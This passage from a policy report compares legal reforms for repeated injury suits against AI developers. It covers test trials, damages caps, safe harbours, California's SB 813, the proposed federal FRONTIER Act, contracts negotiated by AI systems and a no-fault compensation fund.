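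The rule would work best between businesses that can pay. If a warehouse company sued a developer over an AI agent's mistakes, the winner could collect its legal fees from the loser, and neither would face the ruin that threatened Pauline Hughes. Such cases don't require a new law, because the two companies can put a loser-pays clause in their contract.

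## Other ways to limit repeated suits

Loser-pays rules do not address inconsistent verdicts or repeated punishment. Judges can reduce those problems by handling claims together or limiting jury awards. Legislators can go further by setting the standard of care in advance or replacing lawsuits altogether. Each of these reforms also changes a developer's incentive to be careful and how much of the loss injured people bear.

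### Trying a few cases for many

Coordination lets one judge answer each shared legal question once. In the ChatGPT cases, San Francisco Superior Court also chose a single appeals court to review the rulings. If the appeals court publishes a decision on whether ChatGPT is a product, the decision will bind trial judges throughout California.

The judge can then hold a few test trials, as in the social media litigation. In the earlier example of 20 suits for $5 million each, suppose five cases go to trial and the sides settle the other 15 at the average of the five results. A careful developer would expect to pay $25 million, including $15 million for its defence, compared with $70 million if all 20 cases went to trial. A careless developer would expect to pay $105 million instead of $150 million. Either developer would save $45 million in defence costs, and the difference between the two would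 remain $80 million, so a developer would have just as much reason to be careful.

Merck's settlement over its painkiller Vioxx shows how one agreement can resolve thousands of suits. The company withdrew the drug in 2004 and at first insisted on fighting every claim. The first jury awarded a widow $253 million, but Merck won most of the nearly 20 cases that reached juries. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to end about 27,000 suits, an average of about $180,000 each.

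Test trials can help the parties negotiate a settlement but normally cannot force one. In the 1990s a federal judge in Texas tried 160 asbestos claims and used the average awards to set damages for more than 2,000 others. An appeals court rejected the plan in 1998, partly because both sides were entitled to have a jury decide each plaintiff's injury individually.

A class action does bind its members, except those who opt out. It suits small losses like those from the faulty accounting tool. Courts rarely allow one for deaths and serious injuries, because the causes and losses differ so much between victims. One mistaken jury could also decide every claim in a class action, a danger that worried Posner in *Rhone-Poulenc*.

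### Dividing the trial

Georgia's Senate Bill 68, which Governor Brian Kemp signed in April 2025, lets either side in most injury cases ask for a trial in stages. The jury first decides who was at fault. If it finds against the defendant, the same jurors set compensation, and then consider punitive damages if the plaintiff has asked for them. The judge can refuse if the claim is for less than $150,000, or if the victim of a sexual offence would suffer by testifying twice.

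If the Adams case followed this procedure, jurors would decide whether OpenAI had been careless before they heard how the family had suffered. That might reduce the influence of sympathy, but it would not remove hindsight bias, because the jurors would still know that someone had died.

Dividing a trial also saves money when the defendant wins the first stage. Suppose the evidence on damages accounts for $500,000 of the $3 million cost of defending each case. A careful developer that won 18 of 20 trials would save $9 million, and a careless one that won two would save $1 million. Plaintiffs who win the first stage face a longer trial, and all plaintiffs have to prove fault without the evidence that jurors may find most moving.

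### Experts, science panels and specialised courts

In federal court, a judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable. Since December 2023, the rules have expressly required the party calling an expert to show that the testimony is probably reliable. A plaintiff who loses her only expert usually loses the case before trial, which spares the defendant most of the cost. But in 2018 the judge in the federal Roundup cases, Vince Chhabria, thought it was a close call whether to admit the plaintiffs' experts, and his decision to admit them allowed thousands of claims to proceed.

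Strict rules on expert testimony would probably favour AI developers for now. Nobody has an established method for deciding how many weeks of testing a model needs, and few people qualified to assess this are independent of the developers. Judges could therefore exclude sound criticism along with weak criticism.

Courts can also appoint their own experts. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who oversaw the federal suits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the evidence. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show that the implants caused immune system diseases. By then Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, had been in bankruptcy for three years.

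A panel can help plaintiffs too. In 2005 DuPont settled a class action over a chemical called C8, which had contaminated drinking water in Ohio and West Virginia. The two sides chose three epidemiologists, who spent seven years studying its health effects and linked C8 to six diseases. DuPont had agreed not to dispute those links in later suits. It lost the first test trials, and in 2017 it and its former subsidiary Chemours settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million.

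Bayer proposed a science panel for future Roundup claims in 2020. It withdrew the plan after Chhabria questioned whether a panel should take the decision away from judges and juries.

A panel could consider whether long conversations with a chatbot can bring on delusions, a question in many of the ChatGPT suits. A panel would be less useful for deciding whether OpenAI had tested a particular model enough, since that depends on the company's conduct as well as on science. A panel that took seven years would also report long after the company had retired the model.

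Specialised courts would let judges with technical training decide the whole case, including whether the developer took reasonable care. This would reduce inconsistency and answer Ball's complaint that juries overrule experts. However, the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most federal injury suits, and most states do the same. A small group of judges hearing cases against a handful of companies could also come to share the industry's assumptions.

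### Limiting what juries award

California has capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases since 1975. A similar cap for AI cases would make payouts more predictable, but it would not stop juries from disagreeing about fault. Some of the hospital studies suggest that it would also weaken deterrence.

Suppose a legislature caps damages for pain and suffering at $500,000. If those damages make up $4 million of each $5 million award, each award falls to $1.5 million. The $60 million safety programme that prevents 16 injuries would then save the developer only $24 million in damages, so the developer would drop it. A lawyer working for a third of the award would earn $500,000, which might not cover the cost of the case, so lawyers would turn down strong claims as well as weak ones. The cap would hurt families like Suzanne Adams's most, because they have little lost income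 to claim.

Limits on punitive damages directly address the complaint about repeated punishment. Georgia courts allow only one punitive award for the same act in product liability cases. Florida generally bars a second punitive award for the same course of conduct, even if the first came from another state. A Florida judge can allow another award if the earlier ones were totally insufficient to punish the defendant, and then deducts the earlier amounts from the new award.

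One-award rules work if the first jury punishes the developer for the whole decision. In the earlier example of the skipped safety test, such a rule would cut the total from $200 million to the $10 million that each jury thought right. But if the first jury follows *Philip Morris* and awards $5 million for one plaintiff's injury, the rule leaves the developer unpunished for the other 19 injuries. Florida's exception can correct this, but Georgia's rule has no such exception.

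A one-award rule also encourages plaintiffs to race for the first verdict, and no state can impose it on the others. California takes a milder approach. One of its appeals courts held in 1996 that jurors may consider punitive damages the defendant has already paid for the same conduct. Defendants may hesitate to mention those damages, because doing so tells the new jury that another jury found their behaviour outrageous.

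Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che proposed in *Decoupling Liability* (1991) that the defendant pay one amount and the plaintiff receive another. A smaller award to the plaintiff leads to fewer suits and lower legal costs, while a larger payment by the defendant keeps deterrence the same.

Suppose the developer pays $10 million for each $5 million injury that leads to a suit, the victim receives $2 million and the state keeps the rest. If only half the victims think $2 million is worth suing for, the developer still expects to pay $5 million in damages per injury, but courts hear half as many suits. The victims are worse off, because those who sue receive less than they lost and the others receive nothing.

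Settlements could undo the scheme. If a trial costs each side $1 million, the victim expects to gain $1 million from it and the developer expects to lose $11 million. They could settle halfway, at $6 million, leaving the state with nothing. Every victim would sue for $6 million, so the number of suits would rise again. To prevent this, the state would also have to claim its share of settlements, which is difficult when they are private. Georgia applies a version of decoupling to punitive damages in product liability cases, taking 75 per cent of the award after deducting a share of the legal costs.

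### Compliance as evidence or as a defence

A legislature can also tell developers in advance what care requires. The effect on repeated suits depends on how much weight compliance carries in court. Compliance ends the case if the law makes it a full defence, or safe harbour. If it counts only as evidence of care, it may persuade a jury, but the jury can still find the developer negligent.

One reader of Hyperdimensional used carmakers as an example of how evidence of compliance can do little to prevent lawsuits. Carmakers follow detailed international safety standards for software and have outsiders check their work. In Europe this helps them show that they met the state of the art, but American manufacturers complain that they do the same work and still get sued.

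A full defence would answer all four complaints for developers that comply with the standard, since judges could dismiss most claims early. But it would give them no reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a developer runs the required $60 million programme, then finds a $2 million fix that would prevent one of the four remaining injuries and so avoid a $5 million loss. If compliance were only evidence of care, a jury could find the developer careless for omitting the fix. With a full defence, the developer could omit it and owe nothing for the injury.

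Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, shares the critics' worries about inexpert juries and verdicts that come too late to guide other companies. It wants experts to keep the standard up to date, but it also wants injured people to be able to take their claims to court.

Ball, listed by Fathom as a fellow, outlines two safe harbours in Hyperdimensional. In the first, developers would accept a regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on liability. The regulator could be a government agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or a private body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Congress has made a similar bargain for medical devices. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients generally cannot bring state claims over the safety of a device that passed the FDA's full review before sale, unless the claims rest on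 a breach of federal requirements.

In Ball's other version, the companies or a standards body would write best practices, and a company that met them would be protected. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on insurance. Ball admits that politics could distort a central regulator, and that courts might gradually weaken a safe harbour based on best practices.

The same reader who asked Ball about strangers objected to letting "financially conflicted" companies decide conclusively how much care they owe. The reader argued that market pressure would push the standard towards automatic approval, even if the companies meant well. Hand's ruling in *The T.J. Hooper* guards against the same problem. The reader also saw no reason to make compliance conclusive before anyone knew what the standards would be.

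Ball had allowed for a public standards body, and the reader thought that version looked much better. A public body could refuse a weak standard, hear from people outside the industry and withdraw approval after an accident. It would still need staff who understood frontier models, and it might approve a rule that became obsolete within months. An expiry date on each approval would limit the damage, since a developer would lose its protection unless the body renewed its approval.

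### What California's SB 813 protects

SB 813, which became law in California on 9 September 2026, began as a safe harbour. Under the March 2025 version, a certificate from a private body approved by the state attorney general would have been a defence to claims for injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) summarised this as "civil immunity". The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

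Legislators weakened the protection in two steps, as the bill versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In the spring of 2025 they replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption would have helped developers less than it seems to, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. It would have done little in a strict liability case, where reasonable care is not the issue. In January 2026 they removed the presumption as well.

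The final law gives developers no immunity and no presumption, and it does not certify models. It lets a state agency designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, whose audits examine the controls a company uses to comply with state law. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Jurors can therefore consider the audit and still find that the developer was careless. However, failing to meet one of these standards does not by itself make a company liable.

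*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the system as voluntary and starting on 1 January. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for auditors, so the law is unlikely to affect the first ChatGPT trials. Auditors may charge the companies they assess, but their fees may not depend on the result. They may still want repeat business, so jurors have reason to treat a favourable audit with some caution.

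SB 813 therefore does little about the four complaints. It may make a careful developer's evidence easier to understand, and it gives companies some reason to seek an outside opinion. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety, but this is less of a concern because the audit does not end the case.

### Federal law and state suits

As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor any executive order had displaced state tort law for AI developers, and a president cannot repeal state negligence law by order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and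 denied some broadband funding to states with laws the administration considered onerous.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI statutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override them. The dispute concerns statutes like Colorado's AI Act, so even a win for the commission would not obviously affect ordinary injury suits.

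The most developed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It expressly preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and its section on state law does not mention tort. Negligence and product liability apply to everyone, so the suits over Adams, Wan and Tumbler Ridge would very probably continue.

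A developer might still argue that a verdict faulting it for too little outside testing imposes a new "requirement" about audits, since the Supreme Court accepted in *Riegel* that a jury's verdict can count as a state requirement. The exception for general laws is a strong answer to this argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by mentioning tort claims in the text.

The bill would protect auditors much more than developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the auditor committed wilful misconduct, not just that it was careless in approving a dangerous model.

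The bill's test for an adequate safety plan would also make a poor safe harbour. Auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and expected harm of $50 billion, and a $1 million precaution would halve the harm. The model would pass the test without the precaution, even though omitting it would be negligent under Hand's formula. The bill does not make passing the test a defence, but a later bill might.

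The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the statutes the bill's sponsors wanted to displace, including the disclosure laws in California and New York. Plaintiffs can use the protocols companies must publish under those laws, but they might lose little if the laws were displaced, because the bill would require large developers to publish and follow similar protocols.

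In November, Trahan proposed that the Act instead set only a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. She may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and the new Congress will need a new bill.

Industry groups still want a single national rule. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state requirements could drive smaller companies out of some states. That argument applies most strongly to detailed statutes. If Congress used it to justify removing negligence claims without creating a regulator or a fund, victims would bear the whole loss and developers would have much less reason to prevent it.

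### Contracts in place of suits

Ball's most ambitious proposal would replace many suits with contracts negotiated by AI systems. A business that wanted an AI agent would use its own AI to negotiate with the developer's AI over who pays if something goes wrong. Actuarial models would estimate the risk, so a florist might get generous cover and a hospital much less. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and require developers to publish basic safety information. Participating developers would be shielded from tort claims.

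Between two businesses, this could resolve all four complaints. The parties would know the price of a failure in advance, and a developer with a safer model could offer better terms. It would work less well for an individual who accepts whatever terms appear on the screen. Another reader doubted that courts would enforce contracts that AI systems had negotiated, and Ball agreed that the scheme would need a statute. For catastrophes, he suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

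A contract gets its force from agreement, so it cannot bind someone who never agreed to it. Two people can promise to benefit a third, but they cannot give away her rights. Soelberg could accept OpenAI's terms for himself but not for his mother, Adams. If OpenAI's contracts included Ball's compensation for bystanders, Adams's estate might be able to claim it, but the estate could also sue in tort instead.

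OpenAI also could not have just asked Adams to sign a contract. As the reader who raised the problem of strangers explained, the terms she would accept depend on what she could claim without one. If the law gave her no claim, she would have nothing to bargain with. Ball's shield could cover strangers only if a legislature cancelled their claims, in which case the statute, rather than the contract, would leave them with the loss.

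### A compensation fund

The vaccine programme that Congress created in 1986 limited the claims of people who had not agreed to the limits, but it gave them something in return. A person who suffers a listed injury within a set time after a vaccination does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it or that anyone was careless. Specially appointed officials decide the claims without a jury. Congress funds the programme with a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease that the vaccine prevents. The programme usually pays claimants' lawyers even if the claim fails, as long as it was reasonable. Congress capped compensation at $250,000 for a death and $250,000 for pain and suffering.

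Claimants must use the programme first. They can reject the result and sue, but they face restrictions. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that they cannot claim that the vaccine's design was defective.

A fund for AI injuries could pay families quickly and spare them a trial. It would end most arguments over reasonable care, so it would address all four complaints. The main difficulty is causation. Doctors can list a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a vaccination as a vaccine injury, but suicide and delusions have many causes and don't appear within a predictable time of chatbot use. If the fund paid whenever the victim had used a chatbot, it would compensate many people the chatbot had not harmed, and examining every conversation to avoid this would require something close to a trial.

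The fund could also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose five developers share its cost equally, and one of them considers the $60 million programme that prevents $80 million of harm. Even if the fund paid victims in full, the programme would reduce that developer's share by only $16 million, so the developer would not run it. If each developer instead paid for the injuries its own models caused, the programme would save that developer the full $80 million. The fund would then have to decide whose model was responsible, which is easier for a chatbot that keeps transcripts than for a model run from downloaded weights.

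Vaccine makers also face a regulator that can keep an unsafe product off the market, which makes up for some of the lost deterrence. A fund for AI without such a regulator would remove the threat of suits and put little in its place.

### The reforms compared

The table assumes that each reform operates alone and that the legislature makes no other change.

| Reform | Complaints it answers | Incentive to take care | Who bears the loss |
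|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination and test trials | Defence costs; some inconsistency | About the same | About the same as now |
| Class actions | Defence costs; inconsistency | Stronger for small losses, but one jury's mistake affects every claim | Developers pay for small losses that victims now bear |
| Divided trials | Some defence costs | Slightly stronger | About the same as now |
| Strict rules on experts | Weak suits; defence costs | Weaker while the science is young | Victims whose experts the judge excludes |
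| Science panels | Inconsistency about causation | Stronger if the panel is right and quick | Depends on the panel's finding |
| Specialised courts | Inconsistency; some defence costs | Depends on the judges' independence | Depends on the judges |
| Caps on pain and suffering | Some suits, weak and strong | Weaker | The most seriously injured, and people with low earnings |
| One punitive award | Repeated punishment | Weaker if the first award is small | Compensation does not change |
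| Decoupling | Too many suits | About the same, if the state can control settlements | Victims, who receive less or do not sue |
| Compliance as evidence (SB 813) | Very little | Slightly stronger | About the same as now |
| Compliance as a full defence | All four, for developers that comply | Only as strong as the standard | Victims of developers that comply |
| Contracts with a liability shield | All four, between the parties | Depends on the bargain; none towards strangers if the shield covers their claims | Customers as agreed; strangers if the shield covers their claims |
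| No-fault fund | All four | Weak unless each developer pays for its own record | Developers through the levy; victims above the limits |
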